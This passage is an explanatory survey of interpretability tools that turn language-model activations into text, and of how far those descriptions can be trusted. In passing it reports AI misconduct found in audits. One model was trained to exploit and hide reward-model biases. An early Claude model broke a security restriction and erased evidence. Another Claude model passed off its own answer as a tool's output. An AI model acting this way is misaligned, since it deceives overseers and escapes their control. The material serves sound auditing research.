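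Barez and colleagues count it among the method's difficulties that this skill may not carry over to other kinds of content. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to overcome this with more varied training. Their prompts give the layer number, then a placeholder for each activation, then a question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add the target's activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h**:

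**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The formula rescales **v** to the length of **h** and adds it to **h**. If **h** is (3, 4), which has length 5, and **v** is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle can handle activations from layers with very different scales.

The training answers came from three sources:

- **Planted instructions.** These are the questions and answers of Pan and colleagues.
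- **Classification.** Seven existing collections of labelled texts supplied yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement true.
- **Nearby text.** The oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Any text can supply such examples, because the text itself contains the answer.

This gave about a million examples. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

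Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, hinting at a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle had never been trained on activations from a modified model, it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. In another test, they taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% before training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles couldn't have found the answers in the prompts.

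That matters because an oracle can also succeed by guessing the text around an activation and answering from the guess, a shortcut called text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think the planted instructions encourage this, since the questions are often about details that the activations probably don't hold. They replaced them with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. The score reached 0.44 when they also used activations from several layers, training text written by the target model and a stronger signal at the placeholders.

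How people use an oracle can matter as much as how they train it. When Bauer and colleagues asked one why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, its answers scored 1.3 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation and 2.1 when it saw the last 50. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the same oracle answered "No" so often that it was right only half the time. Its probability for "Yes" was much more informative. That probability was higher for the flattering case in about 83% of random pairs of one flattering and one honest case.

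### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can train only on questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. They reasoned that if a description contains what the activation contains, the description alone should be enough to rebuild the activation.

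An autoencoder of this kind has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation **h** in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor reads *z*, without seeing **h**, and produces an activation AR(*z*). Training minimises the average squared error

L = E‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²,

where E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

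FVE = 1 − L / E‖**h** − **h̄**‖²,

where **h̄** is the average activation. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from **h̄**. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced **h̄** would have an error of 0.5 and an FVE of 0. If the descriptions bring the error down to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

A fresh copy of the model hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need at each point to predict the next token. They then trained the verbaliser to write each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3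 to 0.4.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, or training by reward. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. If "a business email" leads to an error of 0.3 and "a request with a same-day deadline" to 0.15, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write the second. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The autoencoders in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

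The loss does not reward descriptions for being readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. The later descriptions can still contain false claims, but they seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning, because translating them into French or shuffling their points barely reduced the FVE.

A higher FVE also doesn't guarantee a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several test scores over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out its steps. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbaliser could achieve a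 low loss by copying the surrounding text, from which an auditor would learn nothing new.

An improved version of the method gives the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of earlier positions, and ends with a short training phase that rewards true claims. It beat the original on most tests. For long transcripts, the verbaliser also described the average of many neighbouring activations. Averaging helped to reveal that a model was making something up, because the signs ran through the whole invented passage, but it hid a secret word that showed mostly at a single position.

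### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where the model replied in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and almost never any other. The model seemed to be treating the user as a foreigner writing in English.

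This suggested a specific fault in the training data, where prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. The researchers later found such data. The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, but they helped the researchers know what to look for.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, then took the difference between the reconstructor's outputs for the old and new versions. They scaled this difference and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line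 with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some verses were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit may have only made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often, although neither word names a number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

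In the most demanding test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from an invented research paper that scoring systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

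The descriptions also raised the success rate when auditors had access to all the training data. But when auditors could search only the first part of the data, which contained the invented research, searching worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing. So the descriptions are most useful when the incriminating data are missing or hard to find. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the modified model and so already had the invented research in its weights. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

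### Asking questions or reading descriptions

An oracle is useful when its user knows what to ask. In the Russian case nobody knew, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that any question would have led them to the same observation. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might answer yes because the question makes it plausible, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

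The wording of a question causes a similar problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple rewording moved the scores by about 10 points in either direction. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Training on one narrow set of questions probably made the problem worse. The email filter's developers would have to try several wordings before trusting an oracle's answer about time pressure.

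*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares all three readers by how much their text helps another language model with an identification task. Descriptions from two autoencoders closed 73% and 77% of the gap to a perfect score. An oracle closed 60% and 47%, depending on the layer, and the logit lens 6% and 21%. None of the three gave usable text about a hint in the prompt, although a linear probe could find that information in the activation. The linear probe, the simplest of these tools, may therefore still be the best one for detecting a single known concept.

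Sometimes the original text is a more convenient source than the activations. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and did far better than Qwen did with either. The descriptions brought out knowledge that the small model had but couldn't report, which makes them useful for studying that model. Someone who only wanted to know the writer's native language would get a better answer from the stronger model.

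Autoencoders also take much more compute to run than linear probes. A description can be about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Describing what changed

Developers often adapt an existing model by training it further (fine-tuning) and want to know what this changed. They could run the same message through the email filter before and after fine-tuning, subtract one activation from the other and describe the difference.

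Verbalisers train on whole activations, so they may not be able to describe the difference between two. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) began by testing this with word analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four models, the descriptions contained the expected word 80–87% of the time at the best position. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word, so the verbaliser had evidently responded to the subtraction.

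Blasi Núñez and colleagues then subtracted the activations of ordinary models from those of their Taboo-playing versions. For most versions, the descriptions of these differences contained the secret word, often at positions before the user's message. Further training on differences raised the share of descriptions with the right word from 9% to 36% for one model, but only from 6% to 10% for another, when tested on secret words not used in that training. Verbalisers can also describe a fine-tuned model's activations directly. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unchanged verbalisers named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. But heavily retraining one model on computer code made its existing autoencoder useless.

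Autoencoders were less helpful than oracles to an auditing agent trying to work out what sort of bad advice a model had learned to give. The agent scored an average of 2.7 out of 5 with the autoencoders' descriptions and 3.2 with an oracle. It scored 3.6 with the Activation Difference Lens, an older method that combines a logit lens with steering and needs no training, and 1.8 by only questioning the models. The autoencoders' descriptions tended to start with the genre and format of a text and mention the advice in passing, so the agent often mistook the format for the main finding.

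### Models that explain their own computations

The readers so far mostly report what an activation contains. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also trained models to predict what would happen if somebody changed the computation. Their training answers came from existing interpretability methods and covered three types of question:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
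- How would the output change if we replaced this activation with one from a different prompt?
- How would the answer change if we removed these words from the prompt?

For the first type, they compared different models as explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column below shows how closely the explainers' answers matched existing labels for new features. The second shows how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted when the described pattern would be active. The explainers had not trained on whole activations. Higher is better in both columns.

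| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, larger | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70 | 21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40 | 43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings. But the close relative did just as well, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The larger model needed extra training to align its activations with the target's, and scored only 64 on features without it. Developers are therefore better off building the explainer from a copy or close relative of the model they want to explain, even if a more powerful one is available.

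The third type of question is closest to what a user might ask, such as whether the filter would still have flagged the message without the deadline. Li and colleagues train a model to answer such questions using the results of removing the words. Activation descriptions seem poorly suited to these questions. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better autoencoder improved the results. They suspect that activations hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

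### Who reads the texts

The descriptions are currently read mostly by researchers and auditors, including AI agents that search the text for them. Anthropic has used autoencoders to audit new models before release. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the descriptions indicated that Claude was treating the task as a test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using such figures only for comparison, since they depend on the number of tokens sampled. In another audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through a security restriction and removed the evidence, which the descriptions characterised as an attempt to avoid detection.

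People outside Anthropic can try the method on two open models through Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* a version that researchers can use from their own programs, with up to 120 requests an hour.

No one seems to have tested these descriptions with everyday users yet. Researchers, language models and automatic word searches have graded them, and they aren't written for laypeople. One from the rhyming experiment begins "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern". For the colleague's email about the contract, a verbaliser might produce "business request with a same-day deadline, polite closing likely next". The recipient would learn that the filter had registered the deadline, but not whether the deadline contributed to the flag.

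## Can a reader trust what the text says about the model?

A description such as "business request with a same-day deadline" is worth passing on to an email's recipient only if it is true. Natural language autoencoders often confabulate, producing fluent but false statements about what they describe. In the rhyming experiment, some descriptions quoted an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

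### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction kept improving. To find out which claims were false, the researchers ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim against the text.

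Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder got the subject right but also mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not name. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and give less weight to a detail that appears once. This is sensible, but the descriptions are not independent evidence. The same verbaliser produces them all from activations that reflect nearly the same text, so it may repeat the same mistake.

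The reconstructor is little help in sorting true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

All these checks cover claims about the input text, which a reader could consult anyway. The descriptions are worth having for their claims about the model, such as that it "suspects a test" or "plans to rhyme with rabbit", and a reader has no text to check those against.

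*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked whether the text before the activation supported them. In a separate test, a language model read only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

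| Model described | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 99% |

The descriptions are evidently informative, even though the text does not support most of their claims. The middle column may overstate how many claims are false, because "unsupported" covers anything the text does not state or imply. For example, a correct report that the model was about to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared.

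A false claim can also carry information. One source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two end much like "Grizzell", which might help a reconstructor.

When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. This differs from Anthropic's flat rate, perhaps because the two teams used different models and judges. The result doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since both could increase as training goes on. Neither team found that better reconstruction makes the descriptions truer.

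### A perfect score for false descriptions

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that a description can let us rebuild an activation without being true of that activation.

Suppose a verbaliser can write only two words. It writes "urgent" for the activation (3, 1), which comes from an urgent message, and "calm" for (1, 1), which comes from a calm one. The reconstructor turns each word back into the right activation. Now suppose the verbaliser swaps the two words in everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reconstructing the activation.

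| Message | Activation | Word before the swap | Word after the swap | Rebuilt activation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | (3, 1) | "urgent" | "calm" | (3, 1) |
| Calm | (1, 1) | "calm" | "urgent" | (1, 1) |

The reconstruction is perfect both times, but after the swap every description is false. The same works for any consistent relabelling σ of any set of texts. If AV(**h**) is the verbaliser's text for activation **h**, and σ⁻¹ undoes the relabelling, then

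AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(**h**)))) = AR(AV(**h**)).

The reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ and gets the same text as before, so its score cannot change. A human reader doesn't have σ⁻¹ and takes the words at face value. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth about the model.

This proof concerns what the score can guarantee, and real autoencoders don't generate words at random. The warm start trains them to write ordinary English, and a penalty during training discourages drift from it. Denamganaï also leaves open whether better reconstruction tends to accompany truer text in the autoencoders that people actually train.

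An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the connection between accurate reconstruction and truthful statements is weak. Zhang and Turner gave one autoencoder a warm start on only implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal autoencoder. According to Denamganaï's account of the study, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one. In the normal autoencoder, the share of claims that a language model judged plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

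*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examines how false text can earn a good score, for example by serving as a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording, much as in the swap of "urgent" and "calm". An independent reconstructor that had never seen those autoencoders' texts was mostly unaffected by the coded wording but still responded to true claims.

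A description can also score well by getting only the gist right, since the reconstructor may need nothing more. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced them one at a time with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed many claims about topics known to be in the activation. Even so, most of the specific claims seem to have contributed little to the score, so training would have done little to correct them.

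### Recognising the conversation but not the facts

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out that activation. The text can do this without describing the activation correctly, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it.

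Denamganaï measured the difference on two models, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of matters such as the topic or what the user had asked for. It then produced false rivals for each account, up to eight that changed one claim and up to eight that changed two. A rival might, for instance, replace "trademark" with "copyright". The judges had to do two things:

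- **Identification.** They had to pick the account of the right conversation from accounts of other conversations.
- **Discrimination.** They had to pick the true account from its close rivals.

The score is the share of wrong accounts that a judge ranks below the right one. Some lineups give away the answer, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving each judge the evidence from a different conversation. The gain is the part of the distance between the floor and a perfect score that the right evidence closes:

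gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A language model that read the Qwen descriptions scored 0.615 on discrimination against a floor of 0.563, so its gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%. The table gives the gains for Qwen, and in its last column the true account has been reworded so that a judge can't succeed by recognising the phrasing.

| Evidence and judge | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination after rewording |
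|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by a language model | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Description, read by a language model | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Description or activation, compared with the accounts as vectors | 58–74% | 17–18% | 2–7% |

After rewording, there was no statistically significant gain from comparing vectors. The judges that did this had apparently favored the original wording rather than the true claims. The language model that read the descriptions kept a small but significant gain. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%, still far less than the gain from the transcript.

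A likely explanation for the poor results is that one activation from near the end of a conversation doesn't hold every detail, since a linear probe on the activation did no better. If so, the verbaliser can't be expected to include every detail, but it still shouldn't make any up. Private codes don't explain the poor results, because Gemma's reconstructor could use the Qwen descriptions as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could. The near-perfect results from transcripts are partly due to the design, because the rivals had already passed a check by another language model that read the same transcripts. No people took part, so the figures for human readers could differ.

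An auditor who has the transcript doesn't need a description to learn what the user asked, so the second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed Qwen's answer, which the transcript doesn't show. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If it chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had changed its answer. For comparison, Denamganaï gave it the same hint pointing to B, which it had chosen without a hint. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the suggested answer, so only the run without a hint reveals which answers the hint changed.

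The activation contained some of this information. Given one answer that the hint had changed and one that it had not, a linear probe ranked them correctly about 73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint; they described the question and its topic. Judges that used the descriptions, or that compared the activation with the accounts as vectors, gained at most 8%.

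This appears to conflict with Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done without a hint. The two studies used different models and hints, so both findings could be right. Denamganaï also read the descriptions at only one position, just before the answer, and descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint. But someone who read only the descriptions just before the answer would have had no reason to suspect that there was a hint.

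### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true description may reveal little about the target model, because the verbaliser is itself a language model and can add facts from its own training. For example, if it detects from an activation that the text concerns the United States, it can add that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the target model had represented dollars.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalisers convey information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. It covers two methods that are older than autoencoders, including the question-answering method of Pan and colleagues. On standard questions about topics such as currencies and athletes, that method was right 64% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, and so was the same model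 when it read only the input text, without any activations. For a second model, reading the text worked better than the method. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a verbaliser extracts anything from the activations beyond what the text contains.

The next test used target models trained on biographies of fictional people. When the details matched the stereotypes associated with a person's name, the question-answering method got the country of origin right 72% of the time. With the details shuffled among the people, it was right only 3% of the time, although the target model had learned the shuffled facts. With invented names and invented countries, it was never right.

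The reverse experiment is more worrying. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on facts about the invented people, then gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on those facts. A faithful verbaliser would have had no favourite food to report, but this one still named the correct food 45% of the time. With at most ten foods to choose from, some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

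Other experiments show that verbalisers can report privileged information. In the Taboo tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the secret words in the descriptions must have come from the activations. The words were not in the prompt, and the verbalisers were made from the original models, which had never learned to keep those words secret. Anthropic's audit of the model with a hidden motive is weaker evidence, because the verbaliser could have drawn on its own memory of the invented research.

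As a simple control, the developers of the email filter could give the verbaliser's underlying language model the message without any activation and ask what a filter would detect in it. If the answer is also "a same-day deadline", the description may still be true, but it adds little evidence that the filter detected the deadline.

### Attempts at repair

Researchers have tried to change the training reward, the information that the verbaliser receives and the model itself. Lek and colleagues changed the reward. In the standard method, the reconstructor has to commit to a single activation. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description says only that it is horizontal. This is true and rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero. For activations of length 1, the smallest expected error is

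2 − 2‖**μ**‖,

where **μ** is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here **μ** is zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description at all. The verbaliser earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), which is just as close to up, (0, 1). Without a description, the best guess lies between the two. Given the description "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out up and move its guess to the right. The description reduces the error, so the verbaliser earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, with less growth in confabulation and fewer writing defects. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording, because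 the reward depends on predicting the activation and not on whether the claims are true.

Bazzani and Mossing end the training of their improved autoencoder, which reads many layers, with 50 steps in which a language model judge rewards claims that the text confirms and penalises claims that the text contradicts. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be wrong. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward doesn't test claims about the model's plans or beliefs, though these may also become more accurate.

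Reading many layers addresses a different problem: the layer that the verbaliser reads may not contain the information. For several of the Taboo models, the standard autoencoder found the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer on which it had trained. Reading more layers reduces such omissions but doesn't by itself make the claims true.

Dingeto trains the target model to be easier to read and leaves the verbaliser unchanged. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training. Each predictor must recover a chosen piece of content from a chosen layer, so the model learns to keep that content in a form that a probe can find. The developers of the email filter could choose time pressure as the content. If a description later mentioned a deadline, they could train a new probe to check the claim without relying on the text.

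In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the chosen content was the presence of particular words. An independent probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. Dingeto then had an adversary edit the descriptions to include false claims while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims, so the reconstruction score was nearly useless as a warning. The probe still ranked true claims above the false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but fell to chance without it. Fewer than half of the verbaliser's own claims about the chosen content were true, so in this setup the probe is more trustworthy than the verbaliser. But developers have to choose the content in advance, which gives up an autoencoder's main advantage, its ability to describe things nobody thought to look for.

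Developers need to test any repair on the task they have in mind. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, checked whether descriptions reveal that a model invented a result after a tool failed. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which an auditor would want to see. They also cite CHIVE, a benchmark that tests whether an interpretability tool helps predict how edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including autoencoders, helped no more than the transcript alone. This matters for the email filter because "Would it have passed without the deadline?" is a question about the effect of an edit.

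### What a user could safely be told

The recipient of the colleague's email might want any of the following statements, and each needs different support.

| Statement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "The message sets a deadline of five o'clock." | Reading the message |
| "The filter registered the deadline." | Repeated mentions in the descriptions, and an independent method such as a probe |
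| "The filter flagged the message because of the deadline." | Removing the deadline and running the filter again |
| "The filter took no account of the sender." | Changing the sender and running the filter again |

A description alone doesn't support any of these statements well enough to show a user. It is a good starting point for the second, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it that way. In one of their cases, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 as if the tool had produced it. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method, which traces how features influence the output, confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when Claude wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it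 had planned to deceive. A user shown only the word "deception" would probably have concluded that Claude had planned it.

The third statement is about a cause, and Šekrst and Geld argue that intervention is the right standard for such claims. In their example, a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the answer could have stayed the same. For the email filter, editing the message is enough. Removing the deadline lowers the score from 1 to −1, and the filter lets the message through.

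Even an intervention can leave it unclear what a description reflects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and the descriptions mentioned testing less often or no more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions reflect the model's belief that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. It is therefore safer to write "the model registered signs of a test" than "the model believed it was being tested".

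Descriptions that never mention the sender are not enough to support the fourth statement. The descriptions in the hint experiment never mentioned the hint, even when it had changed the answer. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's own writing than in the sampled descriptions. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who thinks of descriptions as a model's true thoughts might treat such omissions as proof of innocence. In the email filter, a known sender lowers the score by 3, whether or not any description mentions the sender.

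## Does it help users when a model decides through named concepts?

The developers of the email filter could avoid part of this problem by training a network to detect time pressure, attachment requests and known senders, and to compute the flag from those three values alone, instead of searching an already trained network for time pressure. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks.

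A concept bottleneck model has an encoder *g*, which turns the input **x** into concept values, and a predictor *f*, which turns those values into an answer:

answer = *f*(*g*(**x**)).

In the filter, *g* would be a network that reads the message, and *f* would be the familiar formula, 2 × (time pressure) + 2 × (attachment request) − 3 × (known sender). A user can follow *f* completely, but *g* is as opaque as any other network. Training gives each concept a fixed place in this model, whereas a concept activation vector locates a concept in a network after training.

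The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Independent training.** The encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the predictor learns from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential training.** The encoder learns first. The predictor then learns from the encoder's output, including its mistakes.
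- **Joint training.** Both parts learn together by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

Suppose the encoder often confuses known senders with strangers. An independent predictor would still give "known sender" its full weight, because it learned from the true labels, which are reliable. A sequential predictor would probably learn to rely on that concept less. Joint training could even change what the encoder counts as a known sender, if that improved the flags.

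Using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, all three versions graded arthritis in knee X-rays at least as accurately as an ordinary network. In a test with 200 bird species and 112 visual attributes, the ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the joint version and about 24% for the other two. How much accuracy a model loses by using the bottleneck therefore depends on the task and on how strictly the developers enforce it.

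### Correcting a concept

Suppose a colleague writes from a new address, "Can you call me in the next ten minutes?" The encoder detects time pressure but takes the colleague for a stranger, so the score is 2 and the filter flags the message. The recipient sees the three concept values, recognises the colleague and changes "known sender" from 0 to 1. The score becomes

2 × 1 + 2 × 0 − 3 × 1 = −1,

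and the filter lifts the flag. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. The recipient can also use it to ask questions. Setting time pressure to 0 instead brings the score down to 0, which shows that the message would have passed if the filter had detected no time pressure. Descriptions of activations were poor at answering this kind of question.

An intervention changes the concept values the model has recorded for the message, but not the message itself. If the colleague actually deleted the words "in the next ten minutes", the encoder might change its values for other concepts too. A concept also doesn't have to cause the outcome to be useful. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

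A correction improves the answer only if its source is more reliable than the encoder. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this on a synthetic benchmark about robots. In one setting, a bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time without corrections and 91.8% of the time after perfect correction of at most one uncertain concept per robot. Less reliable "expert" corrections raised accuracy to 88.6%, but only to 86.0% when they covered every uncertain concept. Corrections from a language model lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.5% to 83.9%. Corrections could also reduce accuracy when the set of concepts came from an automated process.

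### Values that carry more than their names

Even a transparent predictor can mislead if the concept values contain information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor using the true values could only guess. A predictor using the encoder's probabilities instead was right 69% of the time.

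The probability that a digit is a 4 also reflects how much it looks like a 4. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the predictor can use those differences to work out which digit it has. In the email filter, the value for "known sender" might be 0.02 for an ordinary stranger and 0.2 for a fraudster imitating a colleague. Both are strangers, but a flexible predictor could learn to treat 0.2 as a sign of fraud. The recipient would then misunderstand what "known sender" contributed. A recipient who correctly changed 0.2 to 0 would also erase the evidence of imitation and might release a fraudulent message.

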